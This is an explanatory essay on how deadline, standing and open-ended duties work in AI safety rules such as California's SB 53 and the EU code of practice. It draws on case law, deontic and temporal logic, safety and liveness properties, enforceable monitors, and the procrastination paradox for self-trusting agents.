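# Deadlines and standing duties in AI safety rules

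## What is the difference between a duty with a deadline and a standing duty?

AI safety rules are the laws, codes of practice and company policies that aim to limit the harm AI systems can do. They consist largely of duties, such as reporting an accident or guarding a model against theft. A duty may require a company to act by a certain day, to keep something true for as long as a certain situation lasts, or to act at some unspecified time. Lawyers dealt with these differences long ago in leases and building contracts. Logicians later defined them exactly, mostly with invoices and bank accounts in mind. Both bodies of work apply to AI developers with little change.

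A company might have three duties. It must report a safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. It must keep its model's weights secure while the model is in use (weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model). It must also publish a safety plan "in due course". California already imposes the reporting duty through SB 53, a law of September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models have a duty similar to the security one. They must protect a model until they release it publicly or decommission it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The safety plan duty is hypothetical, though the phrase "in due course" is familiar from government announcements.

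A deadline duty requires a company to do something at least once before a stated time or event, such as reporting an incident. A standing duty requires the company to keep something true at every moment, such as keeping a model's weights secure, until a release condition ends the duty. The end of the model's use could be a release condition. An open-ended duty requires the company to do something at some future time, such as publishing a plan, with no date or event by which it must do so.

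Logicians call a deadline duty an achievement obligation and a standing duty a maintenance obligation. *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes the two by whether the condition must hold at least once before the deadline or at every instant up to it. *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (2025), a paper on writing duties as rules that software can process, also includes an open-ended duty, in which a doctor must share a treatment with a patient once her lab results are ready. The rule has a start time, and its deadline is set to infinity.

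### The parts of a duty

Formal definitions of a duty are short. *Proving Regulatory Compliance* (Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and van Beest, 2022) defines any duty by a requirement, a trigger and a deadline. *A Real-Time Semantics for Norms with Deadlines* (Hindriks and van Riemsdijk, 2013) uses a trigger, an aim and a time allowed. For example, once a buyer pays, the seller must send a receipt within one day. Legal duties need more parts, because someone has to settle who must act, when the time allowed starts and what happens if they fail.

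| Part | Report an incident | Keep weights secure | Publish a plan "in due course" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Trigger (brings the duty into force) | The incident | The model goes into use | The promise |
| Clock start (counting begins) | Discovery | None needed | None |
| Required act or state | A report reaches the state | The weights stay protected | The plan appears |
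| Time allowed | 15 days | Every moment counts | Unstated |
| Longstop date (latest date, whatever happens) | None | None | None |
| Release condition | None needed; filing finishes the duty | The model goes out of use | None needed; publishing finishes the duty |
| Breach | Day 15 ends with no report | Any lapse | Hard to locate |
| Still owed after breach | Usually the report, late | Security from then on | The plan |

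A duty may fall on a company, a public body or an AI agent, meaning a program that carries out tasks on its own. SB 53 binds both companies and public bodies. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on incidents, beginning on 1 January 2027. It must also set up the mechanism through which developers file, but the clause requiring this sets no date, so a company's 15-day duty depends on the office's open-ended one. An AI agent's duties can be written into the software that governs it. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk label each state of such a system with the obligations then in force and the violations that have occurred.

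The event that triggers a duty is easily confused with the event that starts its clock. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill as requiring reports within 15 days of the incident, but the enacted text counts from discovery. Suppose an incident happens on 1 March and the developer discovers it on 20 March. Counting from the incident, the report was due on 16 March, four days before the developer knew about the incident. Counting from discovery, it is due on 4 April.

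When a deadline runs from an event that may never happen, a longstop date matters because it sets a fixed latest date. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the EU code requires a developer to send updates on a serious incident every four weeks until it is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. If nobody resolves the incident, the updates continue but the final report never falls due. A longstop date for the report would prevent this. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues used a similar rule because their method could reach the end of a record with a deadline still pending. They stipulated that the last state of any record counts as the deadline.

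The conditions that release a developer from a duty can be outside the developer's control. The EU code, as worded in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. A developer's duty to protect its model's parameters can therefore end when a competitor publishes those of a more capable model.

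### How each kind of duty breaks

A dispute over a fence led to one of the clearest accounts of the difference. In 1936 Alexander Larking licensed a company to take sand and gravel from the bed of the Nepean River, beside his grazing land in New South Wales. The company promised to fence a passage for his cattle and put up a gate, but the agreement set no date for the work. Digging began in mid-1937. The company never built the fence, and Larking complained but kept accepting royalties, the last in November 1939 for the quarter to the end of October. In December he tried to end the licence because of the missing fence and gate.

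The outcome depended on whether the company had broken its promise once, in 1937, or was breaking it again each day. By taking the money, Larking would have waived a single breach in 1937, but not any new breaches since October.

In the High Court of Australia's *Larking v Great Western (Nepean) Gravel Limited* (1940), Justice Dixon explained that someone who promises "a definite act" and doesn't do it in time has broken the promise finally, and that any further inaction is only a failure to remedy that breach. Someone who promises to maintain a state of affairs, such as keeping a building in repair or a life insurance policy in force, commits a new breach every moment that it fails to hold. The promise in *Larking* was to build a fence, and nobody had fixed a date, so the judges allowed a reasonable time, which had plainly run out by the end of 1937. The Estates Gazette reports a similar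 English Court of Appeal decision, in which a tenant had a single duty to spend insurance money and broke it once a reasonable time had passed. In cases like these, a court can set the deadline afterwards. Where no court does so, a duty to do something by no particular date is very hard to break, because the person who owes it can always say that they will do it later.

A developer can breach a deadline duty only by letting the deadline pass. If it has 15 days to file, it can file on day 3 and be finished, and if it has filed nothing by day 14, it is still not in breach until day 15 ends. A developer can breach a standing duty at any time, and no amount of extra care completes the duty early. If it must keep its model weights secure, leaving them on an open server for one afternoon is a breach, even after two years of sound security.

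Two duties on the same subject can differ in kind because of their wording. Dixon drew on an 1830 case about fire insurance. If a tenant promises to take out one policy at once and keep it alive, never buying it breaks the promise once and for all. But a tenant who promises that the premises will always be insured under some policy breaks that promise every day they are uninsured.

International lawyers also recognise duties to prevent an event, which a state breaches when the event occurs. Article 14 of the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (Centre for International Law copy) deals with these duties separately, after distinguishing breaches that occur at one moment from breaches that continue. By analogy, a developer that leaves its servers open immediately breaches a duty to *keep its weights secure*, but breaches a duty to *prevent their theft*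 only if someone steals them.

A periodic duty is a series of deadline duties, though it can look like a standing duty. Under SB 53, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates in writing. The developer can breach the duty separately at each due date, and sending one quarter's summary late does not affect the duty to send the next. In the logic of *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022), a tenant cannot be under two rent deadlines at once, because the rent for June becomes an obligation only when its turn comes.

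Statutes also put both kinds of duty in one sentence. SB 53 requires a large developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a "frontier AI framework", its documented method for managing catastrophic risk. Writing and publishing the framework are definite acts, while complying with it is a standing duty. In Larking's case, Acting Chief Justice Rich held that the duty to maintain the fence applied only to a fence that existed. On that reasoning, a developer that never writes a framework breaches the duty to write one but not the duty to comply with it.

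### What the holder still owes after the deadline

A rule that something must be done by Friday leaves open whether it must still be done on Saturday if the deadline is missed. Governatori and colleagues sorted deadlines by whether the rule imposes a duty or grants a permission, whether it concerns an act or a state, whether failure carries an explicit sanction, and whether the duty survives the deadline. These distinctions combine in sixteen ways, and the paper rejects seven of them as senseless. For example, a right to return goods within 30 days cannot continue after the 30 days, and customers face no fine for not using it. Of the nine remaining combinations, three are permissions and six are duties.

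| What the duty requires | Explicit sanction? | Survives its deadline? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| An act | Yes | Yes | Pay an invoice within 30 days or pay a fine as well |
| An act | Yes | No | Deliver a wedding cake before the party or lose the fee |
| An act | No | Yes | Pay an invoice within 30 days, with no fine for lateness |
| An act | No | No | Arrive before dinner |
| A state | Yes | No | Keep a positive balance for 30 days or the bank blocks the account |
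| A state | No | No | Keep a positive balance for 30 days |

Whether a duty survives a missed deadline depends on the deadline's purpose, which the words "before" and "within" do not reveal on their own. A customer who misses a 30-day payment deadline still owes the money. A baker who fails to deliver a cake before the wedding no longer owes it, because the guests have no use for it afterward, though the couple may refuse to pay or claim damages. By definition, a duty to maintain a state until a deadline ends when that deadline arrives.

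In *On the Representation of Deadlines in a Rental Agreement*, Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007) then tried the scheme on a contract for a yacht berth. They found duties to act and duties to maintain, most with explicit sanctions, and no duty to act that lapsed at its deadline. One contract is weak evidence, but the finding fits the ordinary intuition that late performance is usually worth having.

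A late incident report is still useful, because a regulator can learn from it even on day 40. SB 53 sets a separate and much shorter time limit for telling the authorities about an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such a warning no longer serves its purpose once the injury has happened, although a report of the injury can still be useful.

Whether a duty survives a missed deadline can also depend on the structure of the clause. Governatori (2014), in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*, calls a surviving duty "perdurant" and takes his example from an Australian telecommunications code. One provision requires suppliers to acknowledge complaints, and a provision beneath it gives them two working days to do so if the complaint comes by email. A supplier that misses this deadline has broken the lower provision and must still acknowledge the complaint under the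 upper one. The 15-day clause in SB 53 puts the act and the time limit in a single sentence and does not specify what a developer must do once the 15 days have passed.

Dixon denied that a duty to do a definite act keeps renewing itself after its deadline has passed, while Article 29 of the articles on state responsibility preserves the duty to perform despite the breach. The two positions are compatible if the number of breaches is treated separately from what the duty holder still owes. This distinction matters when a law sets a penalty for each violation, because someone has to decide whether a report filed 25 days late counts as one violation or 25.

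Fulfilling the penalty for a breach does not always discharge the original duty. In Governatori's scheme, a holder that fulfils the penalty counts as compliant unless the duty is perdurant, in which case it owes both the penalty and the original act. Similarly, under a United Nations commentary on state responsibility, a state that makes amends does not automatically escape the obligation it breached, though the injured state may waive it. A standing duty is simpler, because the developer must end the lapse and then keep complying until the release condition is met.

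### A short notation

Computer scientists write requirements about time in linear temporal logic, and a few of its symbols show the differences clearly. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (Governatori, 2014) gives the standard readings. F *p* means *p* holds at some time in the future. G *p* means *p* holds at all times. "*p* until *q*" means *p* holds up to the moment when *q* does. A number attached to F sets a time bound, so F≤15 *p* means *p* holds at some time within the next 15 days.

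The safety plan is then F *published*. The duty to keep the weights secure indefinitely is G *secure*, which means there is no future time at which the weights are insecure. Prohibitions are standing duties in this sense. The reporting rule combines the two as G (*discovered* → F≤15 *reported*), or "at all times, if the developer discovers an incident, it reports within 15 days". The rule is permanent, and each discovery creates a new duty with a deadline. A four-weekly update is G (F≤28 *update*), which means the next update is never more than 28 days away.

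"*p* until *q*" has a strong and a weak version. The strong version requires *q* to happen eventually, so "*secure* until *decommissioned*" would oblige the developer to decommission the model one day. The weak version allows *p* to hold forever if *q* never happens, which is the intended meaning of most standing duties.

Governatori wanted to show where this notation fails. He imagined a privacy law that bans collecting personal data without a court order. Anyone who breaks the ban can make amends by destroying the data unread. The law also bans anyone who lacks permission to collect personal data from collecting medical data. An organisation with no court order collects both, then destroys the personal data. It has plainly broken the rule on medical data, and about a dozen legal professionals whom he asked agreed without hesitation. His translation into temporal logic nevertheless classifies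 the organisation as compliant. Because F and G describe what happens over time, the translation renders "collecting personal data is forbidden" as "nobody ever collects personal data". Once somebody has collected some, that formula is false, even though the duty not to collect it still holds, and the ban on medical data that depended on the formula no longer applies.

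## Why can an open-ended duty never be broken?

A developer that has promised to publish a safety plan "in due course" can answer any complaint about delay by saying it will publish later. Its promise, F *published*, is true whether the plan appears next month or in ten years, so nothing that has happened so far contradicts it.

Broersen used this kind of reply in *Strategic Deontic Temporal Logic as a Reduction to ATL* (2006) to argue that every duty to achieve something needs a deadline. His example is a person who ought to stop smoking at some time in the future. However long he goes on smoking, he can say that he will stop eventually, so he never breaks the duty. Broersen adds that most specialists in deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions, would not call something a duty if nobody could violate it. He was writing about software agents, which have to choose what to do now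 based on what they are obliged to do later, and a duty that an agent cannot violate has no influence on that choice.

A duty that nobody can violate may still be a duty. A conscientious smoker may feel bound to quit and stop next week, and it would be odd to tell him that he never had a duty. But he chose the date because he was conscientious. The duty itself gave him no more reason to stop this week than next week, and the problem of delay requires only this narrower claim.

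The same difficulty arises in a puzzle by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, in which a man ought to go and help his neighbours. If the duty is simply F *help*, the man has no reason to start soon. Broersen calls this "indefinite deferral". He therefore adds a condition, "too late", which becomes true after a fixed number of steps, *n*. People who state the duty in English don't give a value for *n*, but Broersen thinks we assume one whenever we make sense of the sentence. The "reasonable time" in Larking's case was a similar limit, but a company deciding whether to build the fence this month has to guess how long a court will later allow.

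### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists arrived at a similar distinction because they needed to prove that programs behave correctly. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat each run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. A run has the property if it belongs to the set. Informally, a safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. (The word "safety" is a technical term here and has no special connection with AI safety.) The exact definitions depend on what a finite record can settle:

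- *P* is a safety property if every run that violates *P* has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy *P*. In symbols, if σ ∉ *P*, then there is an *i* such that σᵢβ ∉ *P* for every continuation β, where σᵢ is the first *i* states of σ.
- *P* is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that satisfies *P*. In symbols, for every finite α there is a β such that αβ ∈ *P*.

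G *secure* is a safety property. If the weights are ever insecure, the record up to that moment contains a breach that nothing later can undo. F *published* is a liveness property, as Alpern and Schneider define the term. However long a record runs without a published plan, it will satisfy the rule if a plan is published in the next state.

Rules on the same subject can differ in whether anyone can prove they were broken. Alpern and Schneider classify "serve requests in the order they arrive" as a safety property and "serve every request eventually" as a liveness property. If an office takes one application out of turn, it has visibly broken the first rule. If it keeps to the order but works so slowly that it never reaches the last application, it has broken the second, but the last applicant can never prove this because the office might still reach them later.

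Many duties mix the two, such as the strong version of "*secure* until *decommissioned*", under which the model must be retired one day. A finite record can show a lapse in security but never a failure to decommission. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property splits in this way into a safety property and a liveness property. For a property *P*, they take the smallest safety property that contains *P* and pair it with a liveness property that excludes only the runs that satisfy this safety property but fail *P*. In the example, those are the runs in which the weights stay secure forever and the model is never retired. A drafter can therefore check any duty by separating the part that a finite record can show to be broken from the part that it cannot, though either part may be trivial.

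### Six steps of a record

A short record of events shows the difference. At step 0, a developer discovers an incident. It leaves its model weights exposed during step 2 and secures them again at step 3. By the end of step 5, it has not filed a report. An observer who can see everything that has happened so far, but not the future, applies three rules.

| Step | What happens | F *report* | F≤3 *report* | G *secured* |
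|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incident discovered | Undecided | Undecided | No breach yet |
| 1 | Nothing | Undecided | Undecided | No breach yet |
| 2 | Weights exposed | Undecided | Undecided | Breached |
| 3 | Weights secured again | Undecided | Last chance to report | Breached |
| 4 | Nothing | Undecided | Breached | Breached |
| 5 | Nothing | Undecided | Breached | Breached |

The observer can announce the security breach as soon as it occurs. It can announce the breach of the three-step rule only at step 4, because a report could still have arrived during step 3. It cannot announce a breach of F *report* at step 5, or even at step 5,000, because a report could still arrive later.

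If the developer files at step 6, the observer can then conclude that it kept F *report*. A finite record can therefore show that someone has kept an open-ended duty, but never that they have broken it. The reverse is true of G *secured*, because a record can show a breach but can never show that the weights will stay secure for all time. Only the rule with a time limit always gets a definite answer, kept or broken, by a known date.

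A time limit makes a duty breakable because it leaves a finite number of chances to fulfil it. In *On Obligations*, Hilty, Basin and Pretschner define "within *n* steps" as an abbreviation for "now, or at the next step, or at the one after that", and so on up to *n*. The rule F≤3 *report* therefore gives four chances to report, at steps 0, 1, 2 and 3. If all four pass without a report, no continuation can satisfy the rule, which is the definition of a violated safety property. The bad thing that must never happen is a run of four steps with no report. Without the limit, there is always another chance to report, so an observer never reaches the last one.

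A duty with a specific deadline is a safety property even if the deadline is distant, as in a duty to publish within 200 years. An encyclopedia article on WordDisk distinguishes a rule that gives a specific bound, which is a safety property, from a rule that only asserts that some bound exists, which is still a liveness property. A duty to publish "within a period to be determined" is therefore a liveness property, like a duty to publish "in due course", until somebody sets the period.

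### What a monitor can detect and prevent

Fifteen years after his paper with Alpern, Schneider asked in *Enforceable Security Policies* which rules a computer can enforce by watching a system run. He considered monitors that follow a program step by step and stop it if its next step would break the rule. Firewalls work this way, as do most operating system security mechanisms. Such a monitor has no information about the future, so its decisions can depend only on the steps so far, and if it rejects a run, it must do so after a finite time. Schneider showed that these monitors can enforce only safety properties.

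One of Schneider's examples is availability, the requirement that users can access a shared resource such as a printer or a database. No monitor can enforce a rule that nobody is denied the resource forever, because a user might still be served after any wait, however long. Schneider contrasts this with a definition Gligor gave in 1984, which rules out any denial longer than a stated maximum waiting time. That limit makes the rule a safety property.

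Being a safety property does not guarantee that a monitor can enforce the rule, and deadlines turn out to be an exception. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, separate the events that a monitor can block from those that it can only observe. The ticking of a clock is an event of the second sort. They compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units. The monitor can enforce this rule by blocking every login until enough time has passed.
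- After a request, the system must deliver within three time units. While the three units last, the system has done nothing wrong and the monitor has no reason to stop it. The breach comes with the next tick of the clock, and the monitor cannot stop the clock.

A monitor can therefore detect a missed deadline but cannot prevent one merely by blocking actions. Similarly, a regulator can find on day 16 that a report due by day 15 has not come, but it is then too late to prevent the breach. Enforcing a deadline thus depends on what happens after a breach, whereas a prohibition can sometimes be enforced by preventing one. For example, software that controls every route by which someone could copy a model's weights can block the copy. Basin and colleagues mention more powerful monitors, proposed by other researchers, that can insert actions of their own. Such a monitor could in principle file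 a bare incident notice shortly before the deadline.

Hilty and colleagues studied duties that come with access to personal data, such as deleting the data within a month. They deliberately left open-ended duties out of their system, reasoning that people who write privacy requirements generally set a time limit. They divide the remaining duties into those with a time limit and those that hold permanently, then divide each kind by whether the party that granted access can see if the other side complies.

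| | Visible to the party that granted access | Hidden from it |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Pay a fee within a fixed number of days | Delete the data within a fixed number of days |
| Permanent | Fetch a fresh copy of the data at least every few days | Do not pass the data on |

A deadline makes it possible to prove a breach, but someone must still be able to collect the evidence. Suppose a hospital gives patient records to a researcher who must delete them within 30 days. On day 31 he has either deleted them or broken the duty, but the hospital cannot see his hard disk. Hilty and colleagues propose making such hidden facts visible through audits and through legal and technical measures, and penalizing violations once they come to light. California's reporting duty is only partly observable. The state can see whether a report has arrived, but the discovery that starts the 15 days takes place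 inside the company.

### A formula for deadlines

In 2004 Broersen, Frank Dignum, Virginia Dignum and John-Jules Meyer designed a logical operator for duties with deadlines. Broersen's 2006 paper extended it to cover what agents are able to bring about. The extended operator, O(ρ ≤ δ : ξ), means that the holder of the duty must achieve ρ before δ occurs or at the same moment, or else suffer ξ, a condition bad for the holder. Broersen's example is the Dutch traffic rule that drivers must signal before they turn, where ρ is signalling, δ is turning, and ξ is being liable to a fine.

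Under the definition, a driver has a duty to signal before turning if and only if no strategy lets her turn without having signalled first and escape liability. The duty therefore depends entirely on the consequence. Legal rules often impose a duty with no explicit sanction, and to fit them into the formula, one has to let the consequence ξ stand for something as minimal as "being in the wrong".

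The formula describes a real duty only if ξ is possible but not inevitable. If ξ is impossible, the rule becomes a constraint on what can happen, as in a car whose steering locks until the driver signals. If ξ is true whatever the driver does, she has nothing to gain by signalling. Broersen also found that when the holder of a duty has no sure way of bringing δ about, his basic definition absurdly implies that the holder must do everything before δ. He ruled this out by adding a requirement he calls "ought implies can avoid", under which a holder has a duty only if some course of action open to it would violate that duty. This requirement makes the premise of the smoking argument part of the definition.

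A formula that contains δ does not always describe a deadline. Broersen reserves the word "deadline" for cases in which the holder cannot postpone δ indefinitely, and he gives a formula for the clearest case, in which δ is certain to occur after exactly *n* steps and at no other time. A driver who must signal before turning can go straight on forever and never have to signal. This does no harm, because the signal has no purpose unless the car turns. But a developer that must publish a safety plan "before its next major release" controls both what it releases and what it calls major, so it can put off the duty by delaying the release or describing it as minor. A clock that restarts whenever the same trigger recurs can also allow a duty to be postponed indefinitely.

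The operator also covers standing duties. Broersen defines a duty to maintain φ until a release condition ψ as a duty to achieve ψ before φ fails, or O(ψ ≤ not-φ : ξ). A duty to keep weights secure until the model is decommissioned becomes "decommission the model before the weights cease to be secure". The developer violates either version at the first lapse in security before decommissioning, though the second sounds perverse as an instruction. A standing duty needs no date because the lapse itself serves as the deadline.

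*Linking sanctions to norms in practice* criticises an earlier logic of deadlines because it could not express a recurring duty such as paying rent. Under its definition, a tenant who paid once could never be in violation, so the logic could not represent a tenant who paid in May and defaulted in June. The remedy was to label each violation with when it occurred, so that a record could contain several violations of one rule by the same person.

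### Burnt books and faulty designs

Broersen raises two objections to his own argument. One is that a person can break an open-ended duty by making it impossible to fulfil. For example, someone who must return a library book some day seems to break that duty as soon as he burns the book. So does someone who must shake hands with the president some day and cuts off his own hands.

Broersen accepts that the objection has force but gives two replies. First, it does not apply to every duty, because a smoker cannot destroy his ability to stop smoking. Second, it distorts the duties it does apply to. If burning the book were the only way to break the duty to return it, that duty would amount to a duty not to destroy the book, and a borrower who kept it on his shelf for life would have done everything the library asked. Broersen suggests adding a separate duty to keep it possible to fulfil the original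 one. A borrower who burns the book breaks this added duty, while the smoker is unaffected.

These replies save the argument but require a qualification. Alpern and Schneider's definition of liveness allows any continuation of the record, including one in which ashes turn back into a book. If we allow only continuations that could really happen, as Hilty and colleagues do when they define a violation, burning the book is a breach that an observer can date to the minute. So nobody can break an open-ended duty *by delay alone*. A developer that has promised to publish its test results some day breaks that promise if it deletes them, but not if it keeps the files and says "soon". The extra duty to preserve the files is a useful standing duty, but a developer can comply with it forever without publishing anything.

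Broersen does not discuss a related objection, which is that an open-ended promise can be broken when the person who made it dies or the company that made it closes. If a company closes without having published its plan, the record is complete and the promise is broken. Alpern and Schneider can represent this because they treat a stopped program as one that repeats its final state forever. But the breach becomes visible only when no one is left to comply or be penalised. Until then, an observer who does not know that the company is about to close has no grounds for complaint.

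The other objection Broersen considers is that a designer may specify that a software agent must be fair, meaning that it gives each of its goals some attention sooner or later. This specification has no deadline, yet a badly designed agent can violate it, for instance if its scheduler always picks the most urgent goal and new urgent goals never stop arriving. Broersen replies that this duty belongs to a different level, because the agent cannot choose its own design and so the specification plays no part in its decisions. On his view, a duty meant to guide those decisions still needs a deadline.

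This is right for the agent, but the objection shows that open-ended requirements can still be useful. A designer can examine the program instead of waiting for a breach to appear in the record. Schneider excludes compilers and theorem provers from his result because they analyse the program itself and can draw conclusions about all its possible runs. According to Alpern and Schneider, a proof of liveness relies on a well-founded ordering. Typically, the designer finds a quantity that keeps falling but cannot fall forever, such as the number of requests ahead in the queue.

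Méry and Merz apply this method to duties in *Event Systems and Access Control*. They model a bank whose clients must repay their loans, and treat the obligation to pay as a liveness property. On their strict reading, whenever a client owes an instalment, the client eventually pays one. On their weak reading, which they prefer for this case, the obligation also ends if the debt disappears in another way, such as an extra payment that clears the loan. They provide rules for proving that a system meets such obligations, but concede that liveness may be too abstract for some uses and that it would be more natural to require payment by the end of the month.

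The method needs a program to analyse. A company is not a program, so a regulator that wants to know whether it will ever publish its safety plan must go by what the company has done so far. Training an agent by trial and error has a similar problem, because no finite trial can prove that the agent has failed an open-ended task.

### Does an unmet duty carry over?

Broersen's argument concerns a duty that never falls due. A duty can also disappear from one day to the next. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) found that if someone ought to visit a sick relative today or tomorrow, and does not go today, it does not always follow that he ought to go tomorrow, though this seems obvious. Their paper, *Algorithmic Ethics*, is mainly about self-driving cars and uses the example to introduce the question of how a machine's duties change over time.

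They use a logic developed by the philosopher John Horty, which derives duties from the value of outcomes. Each possible future has a value. One action is better than another if its outcomes are better whatever everyone else does, and an action is optimal if no available action is better. An agent ought to ensure something if every optimal action guarantees it. The logic recalculates the agent's duties at every moment, without reference to what the agent owed earlier.

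Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give their counter-examples as diagrams of unnamed actions, but the story of the relative can be made to fit. Suppose that on Monday a man can either set out to see his relative, which is worth 10 and guarantees a visit, or take a job in a distant city. If he takes the job, he can then stay, which is worth 6, or give it up and travel back to visit, which is worth 4 because of the trouble involved. Setting out is the only optimal action, so on Monday he ought to ensure that he visits. He takes the job instead. On Tuesday he can still go back, but staying is worth more, so the optimal action no longer includes a visit. He therefore no longer has the duty, even though he did not fulfil it, it did not become impossible, and nobody released him from it.

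Some versions of the carry-over rule do hold. The table gives them in terms of the visit.

| Duty now | What the agent does now | Duty at the next moment | Does the rule hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensure a visit at the next moment | Anything | Ensure the visit | No |
| Ensure a visit eventually | Does not guarantee a visit, but could still do so at the next moment | Ensure a visit eventually | No |
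| Ensure a visit at the next moment | Acts optimally | Ensure the visit | Yes |
| Ensure a visit eventually | Acts optimally, at a time when no visit is possible | Ensure a visit eventually | Yes |
| Visit today or tomorrow | Acts optimally and makes sure not to visit today | Visit tomorrow | Yes |
| Visit today or tomorrow | Makes sure not to visit today, but could still ensure a visit tomorrow | Visit tomorrow | Only in some models |

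The rules that hold without restriction all assume that the agent has acted optimally so far, so if it has not yet visited, waiting was permissible. They don't guarantee that the duty carries over after the agent has failed to do what it should, which is when carry-over matters most. The last rule in the table covers an agent that has acted badly, but it holds only in models where, after any such failure, every optimal action at the next moment guarantees the visit if a visit is still possible. Whoever builds the model has to assign the values so that the duty carries over.

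An agent in this logic can also escape a duty by making it impossible to fulfill. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas point out that a car's duty to avoid hitting the vehicle in front ends once a collision is inevitable. They count this as an advantage, because the controller can then turn to objectives it can still achieve. By the same reasoning, a borrower who burns a library book no longer has a duty to return it.

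A legal duty does not normally work like this. It comes from a text, and a developer's duty to report an incident does not vanish because reporting has become more expensive. But the text has to provide for the duty to continue after a missed deadline, as the Australian telecommunications code does by separating the duty from its time limit. A machine that chooses actions by their value needs the same provision in its values or rules. In both cases, a duty does not continue merely because it once existed.

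A provision that only says the duty continues after the deadline recreates the original problem. Suppose a law requires a report within 15 days and adds that a late developer must still report. From day 16 the developer has an open-ended duty to report, and further delay adds no new breach. Broersen's formula can solve this because it allows ξ, the consequence of failure, to be another duty with its own deadline. For example, O(*report* ≤ *day 15* : O(*report* ≤ *day 20* : *fine*)) means that a developer that misses day 15 must report by day 20, and faces a fine if it misses that date too. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* uses the same structure for litter in a public square. Dropping rubbish breaks one rule and triggers another, which requires the offender to pick it up within a limited time or face a fine.

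## Why would a reasonable agent keep putting a duty off?

An agent can sincerely intend to fulfil an open-ended duty, make no obvious mistake on any particular day, and still never do it. It may trust somebody else to act later. It may weigh today's effort more heavily than tomorrow's. Or it may expect to learn something useful by waiting, which can justify the delay. An observer who sees only that the agent hasn't acted yet can't tell which of these is the reason.

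### Leaving the button to a successor

In December 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that studies the theory of advanced AI, held a workshop on mathematical logic and AI. The resulting reports, listed in MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013), included Eliezer Yudkowsky's "The Procrastination Paradox". Fallenstein and Soares (2014) gave a version of the paradox that needs almost no mathematics in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*.

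An agent wants somebody to press a certain button and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its program stays the same and its successor, the same agent one step later, faces the same choice. By default it presses, but it may do nothing if it can prove that this is at least as good. It reasons as follows:

1. Suppose the agent leaves the button alone now.
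2. Its successor runs the same program, so it will either press the button or leave it alone.
3. If the successor presses, the goal is met.
4. If the successor leaves the button alone, it must have a proof that somebody will press later. The agent trusts its successor's proofs, so somebody will.
5. Either way somebody presses the button, so the agent can leave it alone now.

The successor reasons the same way, and so does every agent after it. Nobody ever presses the button, although every agent has a proof that somebody will.

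People can keep putting a duty off this way without any formal logic. Suppose a developer's head of safety leaves a promised safety plan to her successor because she believes he is conscientious. He leaves it to his own successor for the same reason, and each later head does the same. Each of them is right about their successor's character, but nobody writes the plan.

The error is in step 4, which relies on the assumption that if there is a proof that somebody will press the button, somebody will. In symbols, this is □*P* → *P*, where *P* is "somebody will press the button" and □*P* is "there is a proof of *P*". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that if a formal system can prove □*P* → *P* about its own proofs, it can also prove *P*. An agent that trusts its own system in this way can therefore prove that somebody will press the button without knowing of anyone who will. If it extends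 the same trust to every statement, its system becomes inconsistent and can prove anything, including that 0 = 1.

An agent that lacks this trust and uses only standard set theory can't complete step 4, so it presses the button. But it also can't approve an obviously safe change to its own program, because it can't show that the changed version's proofs will be true. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle, and they point out that it saves the agent from the paradox, because the agent acts when it can't rely on anyone to act for it.

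### Where the chain has to end

Each agent in the chain shows only that somebody will press *if* a later agent makes sure of it. The chain would prove that somebody will press only if it ended with an agent that presses without relying on anyone else, but it never ends. Reasoning that does reach such a base case is well-founded, like the orderings designers use to prove liveness. A comment on *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems from a MIRI workshop, proposes a similar requirement that, for every decision, some particular version of the agent must have done the checking "rather than passing the buck".

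A finite horizon supplies a base case. If step 10 is the last chance to press the button, the agent at step 10 has no successor to rely on, so it presses. The agent at step 9 can predict this and leave the button alone, as can every agent before it. Their trust in their successors is now justified, but the button may stay untouched until step 10, because an agent that doesn't care when the button is pressed has no reason to hurry.

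Limiting the trust itself has a similar effect. Fallenstein and Soares start with ordinary set theory, T₀. They build T₁ by adding the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ by adding the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent using T₇ can trust a successor that uses T₆, which can trust one that uses T₅. After seven handovers the agent is using T₀ and can't justify another, so it presses the button. They found this unsatisfactory because the same limit would let a system justify only seven improvements to its own program.

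Whether a chain of trust can safely continue forever depends on the kind of duty. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (2013) constructs an endless sequence of theories, each of which proves that the next never contradicts itself. Theory *n* assumes that its successor is consistent unless *n* encodes a proof of a contradiction in set theory. A mechanical check can rule that out for any given *n*, but no theory in the sequence can rule it out for every *n*, which blocks the circular argument.

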